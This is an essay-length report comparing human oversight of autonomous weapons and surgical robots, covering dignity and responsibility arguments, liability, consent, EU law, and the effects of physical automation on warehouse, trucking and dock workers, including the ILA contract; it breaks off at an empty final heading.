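Advance approval and supervision have much the same limits for weapons as for surgical robots. The same calculation also shows when supervision helps, but the values differ. Wrongly calling off a planned strike usually loses only an opportunity, which may come again, whereas a wrong strike kills someone. So even a fairly unreliable human check is often worth having before an attack. In missile defence, failing to fire can also be fatal, so calling off a shot is more like interrupting a robot that is closing a bleeding artery.

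Evidence that a machine performs well is less reliable for weapons than for surgical robots. A surgical robot has to cope with differences between patients, but a weapon also faces an enemy who will disguise vehicles, build decoys and look for whatever confuses its sensors. A weapon that did well in a thousand tests may therefore do badly once the enemy has studied it. Feedback is also poorer. A surgical team normally learns within days whether a stitch has leaked, but an attacking force may never find out whom it killed.

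The largest difference is the position of the person the machine acts on. A patient can ask about the robot, refuse it and choose another surgeon, and the operation is meant to benefit them. If a robot were better at clipping a duct, a well-informed patient might want it to make the decision. The patient's consent would then be a strong reason to allow it.

The target of an attack has not consented and is not meant to benefit. Conscripts and nearby civilians have not chosen to accept the risk of being attacked, though soldiers who enlist voluntarily arguably have. Some critics add that being killed on a machine's decision violates a person's dignity. Even without that argument, "whoever produces the best result should decide" is a less useful rule in war, because the two sides disagree about which result is best. A surgeon and a patient both want the patient to recover, whereas a more accurate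 weapon is better for the army that fires it and probably for nearby civilians, but not for the person it hits.

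## Rights, dignity and responsibility as reasons for a human decision

Even people who agree on the best result may not want a machine to decide how to reach it. Some opponents of autonomous weapons think it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, even if it would choose more accurately than a soldier. Others object that nobody could fairly be held responsible for its mistakes. Similar objections can be made to autonomous surgery, where the patient's consent also matters and can be a reason to use the machine.

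### Killing without understanding

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put the dignity argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. He supposed that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war and save lives overall, and asked whether it might still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides to kill should take in what the death costs and accept responsibility for it.
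2. A machine can do neither, because it has no morality and no life of its own to lose.
3. A machine should therefore not decide to kill, however accurate it is.

Heyns treated dignity as an overriding consideration. He argued that if killing by autonomous weapons is wrong in principle, no level of technical competence can justify it, even against enemy soldiers. This appeals to campaigners because an objection based on dignity, unlike one based on poor accuracy, still holds once the machines improve. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* argues for putting dignity first.

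*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion from the law. Attackers have to weigh civilian lives against a military aim, and Asaro argues that neither has a fixed value a program could look up. The law requires a person to do the weighing, even if a program could produce an acceptable answer. He compares this to a trial, in which the right to due process is a right to question the rules and appeal to another person's understanding. A program would not be an acceptable replacement for the judge, however well it performed. He concludes that a person must judge whether lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case".

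Much killing by people is also wrong under the first premise. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may know nothing about whoever is there, and an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds hardly grasps the seriousness of killing someone. Sharkey (2018) reviews such criticisms in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* and concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too, so opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone.

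Defenders of the argument can reply that a gunner is at least capable of caring. Heyns notes that soldiers sometimes show more compassion than the law demands, which a machine built to meet the legal minimum would not do. This is a good reason to keep soldiers involved, but it is partly about results, since some people will live because a soldier held fire. The capacity to care makes no difference to people killed by a gunner who never thought about them.

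The second premise is true of the machine but leaves out the commander who sent it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea has considered the crews about as much as a captain who fires an ordinary missile at them. But a commander who sends one into a city to look for men with rifles has not considered any particular person. The dignity argument is therefore much stronger against weapons that search for people. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether, and under what conditions, an autonomous weapon could meet a standard of basic respect.

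The victims might also prefer the machine. Suppose an army is going to attack an ammunition store beside a village. The attack will kill ten villagers if people choose the targets and four if a machine does. The villagers would presumably choose the machine, and it would be strange to tell them that their dignity requires the deadlier attack. This suggests that dignity can be outweighed, which Heyns denies. The villagers' preference does not prove that the machine respects their dignity, because a prisoner may prefer a beating to execution and the beating is still degrading.

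If software could tell civilians from soldiers better than any person, Asaro would have it advise the soldier, who would still decide. The villagers would then get both the machine's accuracy and a person's judgement. This works only if the soldier follows good advice, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people with the final say over a more accurate AI usually made the results worse. The loss may be acceptable in a planned attack, where a wrong refusal usually means only a missed opportunity. Dignity is a good reason for a person to decide on attacks against people even if the decisions are somewhat less accurate, but it does not justify an unlimited loss of accuracy.

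### Dignity in surgery

Heyns distinguished surgical robots from weapons because the robots do not decide to kill. Extending his argument to any grave effect on a person would imply that a defibrillator violates a patient's dignity, because it shocks the heart without understanding anything about it. Few patients would find the shock undignified, since the device acts for their benefit and they normally agreed to have it.

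The argument has more force when an operation involves a judgement about how someone should live. Removing a tumour of the larynx may leave a patient without a voice. The patient should decide whether to accept that, preferably with a doctor who understands what losing a voice would mean. Once they have decided, it matters much less to their dignity whether a surgeon or a program performs the operation.

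The argument also applies when a machine decides who gets an operation. Asaro lists the denial of healthcare among the automated decisions that might raise similar objections. If software refuses someone surgery, they may need to explain why their case is an exception, which requires a person who can understand the explanation and change the decision.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. He argued that we can hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The behaviour of a learning machine depends on what it learns, so its makers and operators cannot predict everything it will do, and nobody may be responsible for some of its actions.

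Robert Sparrow applied the question of responsibility to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted it. Nor can we meaningfully punish the weapon, which cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

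Military law leaves a similar gap in responsibility. Under the laws of war, a commander answers for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to act. Heyns doubted that commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough to be held liable under this rule.

Some philosophers deny that the gap exists. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ordinary ways of holding people responsible are varied enough to cover harm done by machines. A simpler version of the reply compares the machine to a dangerous dog. The owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite, but is still responsible for the bite because they knew the risk and let the dog out.

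The disagreement is mostly about what someone has to know to be held responsible. Matthias requires some ability to predict what the machine will do, while the dog owner only has to know the risk. Knowing the risk seems to be enough in most cases. A manufacturer that knows its robot cuts the wrong duct once in 2,000 operations cannot predict which patient it will injure, but has knowingly exposed all of them to the danger.

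A gap remains if everyone took proper care and nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. But new drugs also have side effects that nobody foresaw, and we usually respond by compensating the patients and changing the advice to doctors. Unforeseeable harm is a reason to introduce a technology slowly, but it does not show that we should stop using it.

The gap is also a weak argument for having a person make each decision, because there are other ways to hold someone responsible. Heyns suggested assigning responsibility before a weapon is used, dividing it among several people, or recording every lethal use and requiring a review afterwards. But assigning responsibility in advance is fair only if the person can refuse to use the machine and knows enough about it to judge when to refuse.

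### Operators who take the blame

Putting a person in charge can even create a new injustice. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

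One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then put the plane into a stall and did not recover. They made serious mistakes, but they had to take over suddenly with confusing information, and the automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. An account that mentions only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the system and the training.

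If the main reason for requiring a human decision is to make someone responsible, a hospital could meet the requirement by having a surgeon press a button before every cut, without giving the surgeon the time or information to judge it. This would make the surgeon easy to blame without making the patient any safer. Responsibility should follow control, as the tracing condition for meaningful human control implies, and a person who could not have prevented an injury should not be held responsible just because they were closest to it.

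### A supervised robot cuts the wrong duct

Suppose a hospital buys a robot trained to remove gallbladders. A surgeon clears away the tissue and marks the gallbladder's duct on a screen, then watches with a hand near the stop button. The robot cuts the main bile duct instead. The patient needs major surgery to repair it and may have liver problems for years.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, notes that formal precedent is scarce. Lawyers would mostly have to apply the ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

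The surgeon is liable for negligence if their care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon and this caused the injury. The outcome could depend on how long the surgeon had to react. A competent supervisor should have stopped the robot if the screen showed it heading for the wrong duct for five seconds, but nobody could have reacted if it changed course a fifth of a second before cutting. Even then, the surgeon might be at fault for an earlier decision, such as using the robot on a badly inflamed gallbladder against the manufacturer's advice.

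**The hospital** is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American surgeons are not employed by the hospitals where they operate. It is also liable for its own failures, such as poor training or maintenance, or asking one surgeon to watch two robots. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* argues that responsibility in robotic operations can extend to the bedside assistant and the nurses, because setting up and watching the robot are partly team tasks.

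A manufacturer can be liable for a defective design, inadequate testing or a failure to warn. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that Intuitive Surgical had to warn the hospital that bought its surgical robot, as well as the surgeon. A manufacturer that knew its robot often failed on inflamed tissue would therefore have to tell both the hospital and the surgeon.

The table shows how the cause of the error might affect the result. It is simplified because courts often divide liability and national laws differ.

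| What went wrong | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| The surgeon marked the wrong duct and the robot cut it | Surgeon, and the hospital as employer |
| The robot headed visibly for the wrong duct while the surgeon looked away | Surgeon and hospital, perhaps also the manufacturer |
| The robot switched ducts too fast for anyone to react | Manufacturer |
| The hospital did not pass on a warning about inflamed tissue | Hospital |
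| The error was unforeseeable and everyone took proper care | Perhaps nobody under negligence law |

In the United States, whether an injured patient can sue a robot's maker also depends on how the FDA reviewed the robot. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. Makers have much less protection if the FDA cleared their device as equivalent to an older one. If more autonomy leads the FDA to require the strictest review, patients may get safer robots but find it harder to sue when one injures them.

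European patients injured by a robot should soon find it easier to claim compensation. A new EU directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly includes software. The patient has to show that the robot was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

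Proving what caused an injury would be the main practical difficulty under any of these rules. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* says that a central challenge for courts is distinguishing human error from device malfunction. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* says claimants should distinguish a design defect from the doctor's action, and concludes that doctors must supervise AI in robotic surgery. But supervision does not show whether the defect or the doctor caused the injury. A recording of what the robot's cameras saw, what the screen displayed and when the surgeon reacted would be much more useful. Without one, a court may find it easier to examine the surgeon's conduct than the software.

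According to the SAGES white paper, surgeons interviewed generally regard themselves as the "captain of the ship", with ultimate responsibility for the patient, so they seem ready to accept the blame. This attitude serves patients well when the surgeon is in command, but if the robot moves faster than anyone can react, the surgeon is blamed for harm they could not have prevented.

A patient has to live with an injury even when nobody was at fault. New Zealand compensates people for many treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault. A scheme like this could pay the patient, but it would need a separate way to make manufacturers fix dangerous robots.

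### What a patient must be told

Consent gives patients a say before anything goes wrong. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. Some American states use a similar test, while others base the duty on what doctors normally disclose.

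The machine's role probably counts as significant when it affects the risk or who makes an important decision. Telling a patient that the operation is "robot-assisted" is not enough, because the phrase covers both a da Vinci and a robot that chooses its own cuts. *At the cutting edge*, on autonomous surgery, wants patients to hear about the system's capabilities and risks and about how far a human operator is involved. For the gallbladder robot, the surgeon could explain:

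- which steps the robot carries out and what it decides during them
- who will watch, and whether they could stop a wrong cut in time
- how often patients are injured with the robot and with the surgeon operating by hand
- who takes over if the robot fails, and how often they have done the operation without it

The surgeon and the manufacturer may both be unable to explain how a learned model produces a particular movement. Patients can still consent, since they also do not understand how a surgeon's brain guides a hand. They mostly need to know the past results, the alternatives and who is in charge. If there are too few results to estimate the risk, the surgeon has to tell them.

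In a 2016 survey of 747 people, 21% thought that surgeon-controlled robots acted autonomously during surgery. Some patients may therefore refuse surgery with a da Vinci, which a surgeon controls, because they fear it will operate on its own. Others might agree to a much more autonomous robot because they assume it is like the one used in a relative's surgery.

### What patients accept

Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) cite that survey, among others, in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, and ran their own online survey of 1,221 American adults. Respondents were more positive about surgeon-controlled and "semiautonomous" robots than about autonomous ones. The semiautonomous robots in this survey only guided the surgeon, so respondents were comparing robots that act alone with robots that do not.

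People with more education and better health were more positive about autonomous surgery, while age made no clear difference. Shen and colleagues also conclude that worries about safety and reliability shaped people's attitudes, but their evidence for this is weak because answers to questions meant to measure the same worry often hardly agreed. They collected the data in October 2020, before most people had used a capable AI system, so attitudes may have changed since.

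In a more recent study, *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had had surgery at one American medical centre and asked them about particular decisions. Here "semi-autonomous" meant that the robot could perform some actions without the surgeon controlling it. The table shows how many participants were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have such an operation.

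| Question | Highly willing |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous surgery in general | 56% |
| If the robot controls the instruments | 43% (46% in the paper's abstract) |
| If the robot controls decisions that could cause a disability | 14% |

The difference between the last two rows fits the distinction between doing the work and having the authority to decide. Many patients would let a machine handle the instruments, but few would let it make a choice that could leave them disabled. One participant would ride in an autonomous car but wanted a human to make the final decision in surgery. Participants were also more willing to accept a machine for simple operations, such as removing an appendix, than for brain surgery.

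Wu and colleagues asked separately how much control the surgeon and the robot should have. Nearly all participants wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over every part of the process, yet 38% also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments. Some participants must have wanted both, as Shneiderman recommends, though they may not have considered what would happen if the two disagreed. More surprisingly, 32% wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the task of considering the patient's preferences.

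The sample was small, and fewer than one in ten of the people the researchers approached took part. The questions were also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they need an operation. Still, willingness does not depend on expected results alone. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 727 people in which 72% believed robotic surgery gave better outcomes, but 55% preferred conventional surgery.

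### The right to a safer operation

Any right to a human decision in surgery belongs to the patient, not the surgeon. Suppose a robot injures one patient in 1,000 and a surgeon working by hand injures three in 1,000. A patient who knows this and chooses the robot has a strong claim to it. If the hospital refused for the sake of the patient's dignity, it would triple the patient's risk of injury to protect a right the patient did not want to use.

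The patient should also be free to choose the surgeon and accept the extra risk. Competent adults can refuse even life-saving treatment, but they cannot always demand the alternative. If operating by hand takes twice as long, each such choice may delay someone else's operation, so a public hospital could reasonably limit how often it offers manual surgery.

A patient's consent can overcome the dignity argument against automating most steps of an operation. Someone still needs to be responsible for mistakes, because a patient who accepts a known risk has not agreed to carelessness.

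#### Where there is no surgeon

The case for the machine is strongest for people who cannot get a surgeon at all. In 2015 the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery and anaesthesia when they needed it, and that low- and middle-income countries needed another 143 million operations a year. The poorest countries had over a third of the world's population, but only 6% of the 313 million operations performed each year. These estimates are more than ten years old, but a shortage of this size would take a long time to fix. If a surgeon does 400 operations a year, it would take about 360,000 more surgeons to perform 143 million.

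A robot could be worse than a surgeon and still be far better than no treatment. Suppose that a condition kills 50% of untreated patients, 5% of those a robot operates on and 1% of those a surgeon operates on. Where no surgeon is available, insisting on one would lead to 45 more deaths per 100 patients than letting the robot operate, and a right to a human decision is worth little to patients who would die waiting for one.

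But autonomous robots will not provide this surgery soon. None can perform a whole operation on a patient, and an operation also needs anaesthesia, sterile instruments, electricity and care afterwards. Someone has to take over if the robot fails, so even telesurgery needs a surgeon at the bedside.

Countries can also train more people to operate. Mozambique trains clinicians who are not doctors, and a 2007 study found that they performed 92% of major obstetric operations in its district hospitals. A government with a limited budget should compare the robot with this option as well as with no surgery. Otherwise it might give poor patients a machine that rich patients would refuse, when the same money could have paid for a person to operate.

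### What European law grants

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a safe stop. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

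This protects a person's ability to intervene but does not require a person to decide. A robot that chose every cut while a surgeon watched could comply, if the surgeon could understand and stop it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators did not write a similar rule for irreversible surgical cuts.

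Surgical robots with AI do not yet have to comply with the European Union AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules to 2 August 2028. Robots already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A robot that only follows rules written by engineers may not count as AI under the Act, so some bone-milling robots could remain outside it.

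Article 14 may also change before it applies to surgery. The European Commission can limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where medical device law gives equal or better protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical devices and apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent.

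The Act does give some people a right to an explanation of significant decisions made with the high-risk systems listed in its third annex, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. That list includes software that ranks emergency patients, so a patient could demand to know why they were ranked low. Surgical robots are high-risk under a different annex, so the right apparently doesn't cover what a robot does during an operation.

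#### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to granting a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

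It is unclear whether a robot's cut counts as a "decision" under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, since the regulation's own examples are online credit applications and recruitment. A supervised robot may also fall outside the rule because a person is involved, but only if that involvement is real. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, a surgeon's signature on a plan they could not judge might not be enough to make the decision human.

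The European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change.

#### The Council of Europe's convention

In its convention on AI and human rights, the Council of Europe asks states to give people effective remedies, a way to complain, and enough information to contest decisions that AI makes or substantially informs. The convention does not grant a general right to have a person decide.

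The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026. A month later, it counted 21 signatories. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

| Rule | Does it protect a decision by a person? | Does it give a chance to contest? |
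|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, only the ability to oversee and intervene | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | It gives an explanation, but apparently not for surgical robots |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes by default, with broad exceptions | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Yes, through national law |

The chance to contest a decision is valuable when the decision can be reversed. If software refuses a patient an operation, the patient can appeal and have it the following month. But once a robot has cut the wrong duct, contesting the decision can bring only compensation. Neither the AI Act nor the convention protects people against weapons, because the Act excludes purely military systems and the convention excludes national defence.

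For a patient who wants a person to decide, the ordinary right to refuse treatment is more useful than any of these rules because it applies before surgery begins. But it does not oblige the hospital to provide a surgeon who can operate without the robot.

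## The workers whose physical tasks are automated

A patient who insists on a human surgeon wants a person to make the decisions. The surgeon has a different interest, because operating is also a livelihood. For crane operators, warehouse pickers and truck drivers, the pressing question is usually whether they will still have paid work.

### Augmentation and replacement

A machine augments a worker when it makes that worker's contribution more valuable, often by letting them do something they could not do before. It replaces a worker when it does what the employer was paying them for. Automating a step can have either effect, although many economists use "automation" to mean only replacement. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, notes that an employer will pay much more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. But one bulldozer does the work of many people with shovels,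 so it augments the driver and replaces the other diggers.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. Aircraft mechanics need specific training, and their median pay in the United States was $79,000 in 2024.

| Tool | What the software does | What the mechanic does | Likely effect on today's mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
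| Automator | Watches through a camera on the hard hat and gives every instruction | Follows the instructions, with no special training | Lower pay, because almost anyone could do the job |
| Assistant | Suggests tests and repairs, and completes the paperwork | Diagnoses and repairs, including rarer faults | More advanced work, but more competition from beginners |
| Liftoff | Trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft and advises them on the job | Learns work that few people can do yet | New and scarce skills |

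The Automator's software takes over the judgement, which is what airlines were paying for, and leaves all the physical work to a person. The da Vinci surgical robot takes over physical work and leaves the judgement to surgeons, and those who use it remain highly paid. So whether a tool augments or replaces someone depends on which tasks remain and how many other people could do them.

It also depends on who gets the gains. Suppose the Assistant lets a mechanic service three aircraft in the time that two used to take. With the same software, the airline could raise pay, lower fares, keep the profit or dismiss a third of its mechanics.

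### The Turing trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks engineers have been too keen on imitating people ever since, and that this could lead into what he calls the Turing trap:

1. A machine that matches a person's abilities can take that person's place.
2. Workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power, so more of the income goes to the machines' owners.
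3. Economic power brings political power.
4. People with neither kind of power cannot make the owners share, even if there is plenty for everyone.

A government could in principle tax the owners and support everyone else. Brynjolfsson worries that recipients would have little power to stop the owners from ending this support if they wanted to. He compares the arrangement to free trade, whose winners were supposed to compensate the losers but mostly didn't.

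He argues that several groups have too much incentive to replace people. Engineers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers can replace a worker with a machine at one step without reorganising the rest of the process. The American tax system also favours replacement. If two firms each make $1 billion in profit, but one employs a thousand people and the other nobody, the first firm and its workers pay much more tax in total.

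Acemoglu and his co-authors add that high wages can give employers another incentive to automate. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because they have a strong union, and economists call the difference a rent. A worker who earns $40 an hour but could earn only $25 elsewhere, for work worth $25, receives a rent of $15. Replacing this worker saves the employer $40 an hour but frees the worker for work worth only $25, so the employer can profit even when the machine wastes resources.

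| Hourly cost of the machine | Employer gains | Worker loses | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $5 | $15 | −$10 |
| $20 | $20 | $15 | +$5 |

The employer would buy either machine, but only the cheaper one makes society richer. The net effect on society would be worse with either machine if the worker could not find another job.

#### Objections

Both papers accept that replacement has benefits. It can lower prices, and Brynjolfsson notes that dangerous, dull and dirty tasks are often the first to be automated. In the United States, roughly a thousand drivers of trucks and delivery vehicles die at work each year. Replacement can also fill labour shortages. When Japan capped truck drivers' overtime in 2024, forecasters warned that by 2030 the country might lack about a third of the freight capacity it needed.

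The economist Joshua Gans makes a different objection, that nobody can reliably predict whether a technology will help workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors rate tools that spread expertise as ambiguous, because such tools expose experts to competition. Gans replies that universal schooling also exposed the few people who could already read to competition, and nobody calls schooling bad for workers. He also finds it hard to connect the policies in the paper to any particular market failure.

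Gans is right about prediction, but his second criticism is only partly fair. The tax system's bias is a specific distortion, and a government could correct it without predicting what any machine will do. But evidence is missing on how much automation is excessive, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they have only anecdotal evidence that developers focus too much on replacing people.

### Where physical automation stands

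#### Warehouses

Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees. Most of the robots carry things. Only a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or parcels, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. One of these arms, Vulcan, takes items from high and low shelves so workers don't have to climb ladders or crouch. In early 2025 it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 91%. For about 19% of requests, the software could not plan a way to get the item and a person had to do it, so Vulcan appears to have completed a little under three-quarters of its requests.

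Amazon plans to more than double its number of robotic arms in 2026, but not every design has lasted. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a new system of coordinated arms in October 2025, and Amazon had stopped using the system by February 2026.

*Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a journalist's visit to an Amazon warehouse in California where people now do more monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting. But a visitor can't see how many more people Amazon would have hired without the robots. In October 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal documents in which Amazon's planners expected robots to let it avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring plans.

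A 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review* found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones than its traditional warehouses, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026). On these figures, robots increase the total number of injuries if minor injuries are more than about half as common as severe ones in traditional warehouses. In Reddit posts read for the study, workers described robotic warehouses as easier on the body but more mentally tiring, because of the repetition and the faster pace.

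A likely explanation is that the robots took over the walking. Pickers used to walk between shelves, which was tiring but varied their movements. Now they stand in one place and make the same reaching motion repeatedly as robots bring the shelves to them. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) mentions an expert's concern that robots could "dictate the pace of work". If so, these workers have lost some of their tasks and also some control over their movements.

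Amazon rejects union reports of higher injury rates at robotic sites as flawed and out of date. It says that its rate of recorded incidents has fallen by 43% since 2019, and its rate of injuries that cause people to miss work by 70% (InternetUA, *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук*, 2026). These figures cover the whole company, so they do not show whether robotic warehouses are safer than the others.

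#### Driving and humanoid robots

Driverless taxis are an established business in several American cities. Waymo, the largest operator there, reported that over 57 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. This was the company's own research, and results from city taxis are weak evidence about the safety of driverless heavy trucks on motorways.

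Trucks matter more for employment because about 2.2 million Americans drove heavy trucks in 2024. Their median pay was about $57,000. Aurora, an American company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, although Aurora said the truck did not need one.

Humanoid robots are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. The developer Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over 11 months, which is useful but very repetitive work.

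#### Jobs and pay across the economy

The best studies of robots and employment concern older industrial machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) compared American regions from 1990 to 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.4%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Many factory workers stayed with their employers and took on different tasks. The contrast suggests that the effect on workers depends on more than the robots themselves.

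### The East Coast dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts. Its members went on strike for three days in October 2024, and in early 2025 they ratified a six-year contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The top hourly wage will rise from $39 to $63 (Fortune, 2025). The table gives the contract's main rules on technology, taken from the text USMX published.

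| Technology | Rule until September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Forbidden |
| Remote operation of the cranes that load and unload ships | Forbidden |
| Automation or AI that does clerks' work | Forbidden |
| Remote operation of new cranes that stack containers in the yard | Allowed, if an operator controls the container when the crane serves a ship or truck |
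| Other new technology | Allowed once the two sides agree on staffing or an arbitrator decides |

The first rule is weaker than it looks, because the contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". A crane that needed a person only to press a button might be allowed. At one New Jersey terminal, yard cranes already travel part of their route without human input, while workers lift and place the containers remotely, using video. An ILA leader claimed in 2024 that such cranes did 95% of their work automatically, according to Recycling Today. The claim of "full protection against automation" in the ILA's announcement is therefore an exaggeration.

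The ban on remote ship cranes is stricter, but it doesn't protect human decisions, because a remote operator makes the same choices as one in the cab. The operator may, however, lose the guarantee of one job per crane. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* explains that video control lets employers assign several yard cranes to one worker. If each worker ran four, a yard with 12 cranes would need three operators. If those cranes were new, the contract would require 12 operators whenever the cranes were serving ships and trucks at the same time.

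An employer that wants new technology must notify the union before buying it. Local talks can last 120 days, a joint committee then has 30 days, and after that an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a machine for seven months or more, but it cannot veto one that the contract permits. If an independent audit finds that a terminal has broken the rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day.

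The contract also continues an older way of sharing the gains. Shipping containers eliminated much of the work of handling loose cargo, and since 1960 employers have paid a "container royalty" on each ton that union members do not pack or unpack. At busy ports, the new terms could add tens of thousands of dollars per worker each year. The royalty compensates dockworkers without keeping anyone in an unnecessary job, but it does not help people the ports would otherwise have hired.

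#### Since the agreement

The text that the employers printed in April 2026 still included the rules on technology. There is little public evidence yet of how many cranes or jobs the new procedure has produced. Before the deal, the Port of Virginia reportedly planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it had. The ILA held a conference against automation with foreign dock unions in Lisbon in November 2025.

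The West Coast dockworkers' union, by contrast, accepted the employers' right to automate in 2008, which led to two automated terminals in southern California, according to a letter from the employers' association, PMA (2019). East Coast employers complained in USMX (2024) that the ILA's demands would "move our industry backward". However, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The East Coast contract may therefore have held back productivity less than the employers feared.

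Dockworkers could win these terms because ports cannot easily do without them, which fits Brynjolfsson's account of bargaining power. MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026) reports that even a strike by about 250 watchmen, 2% of the workforce at these ports, would disrupt terminals that handle more than half the cargo. Warehouse pickers have much less leverage, since their employer can often send an order to another warehouse.

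### Rights to be consulted

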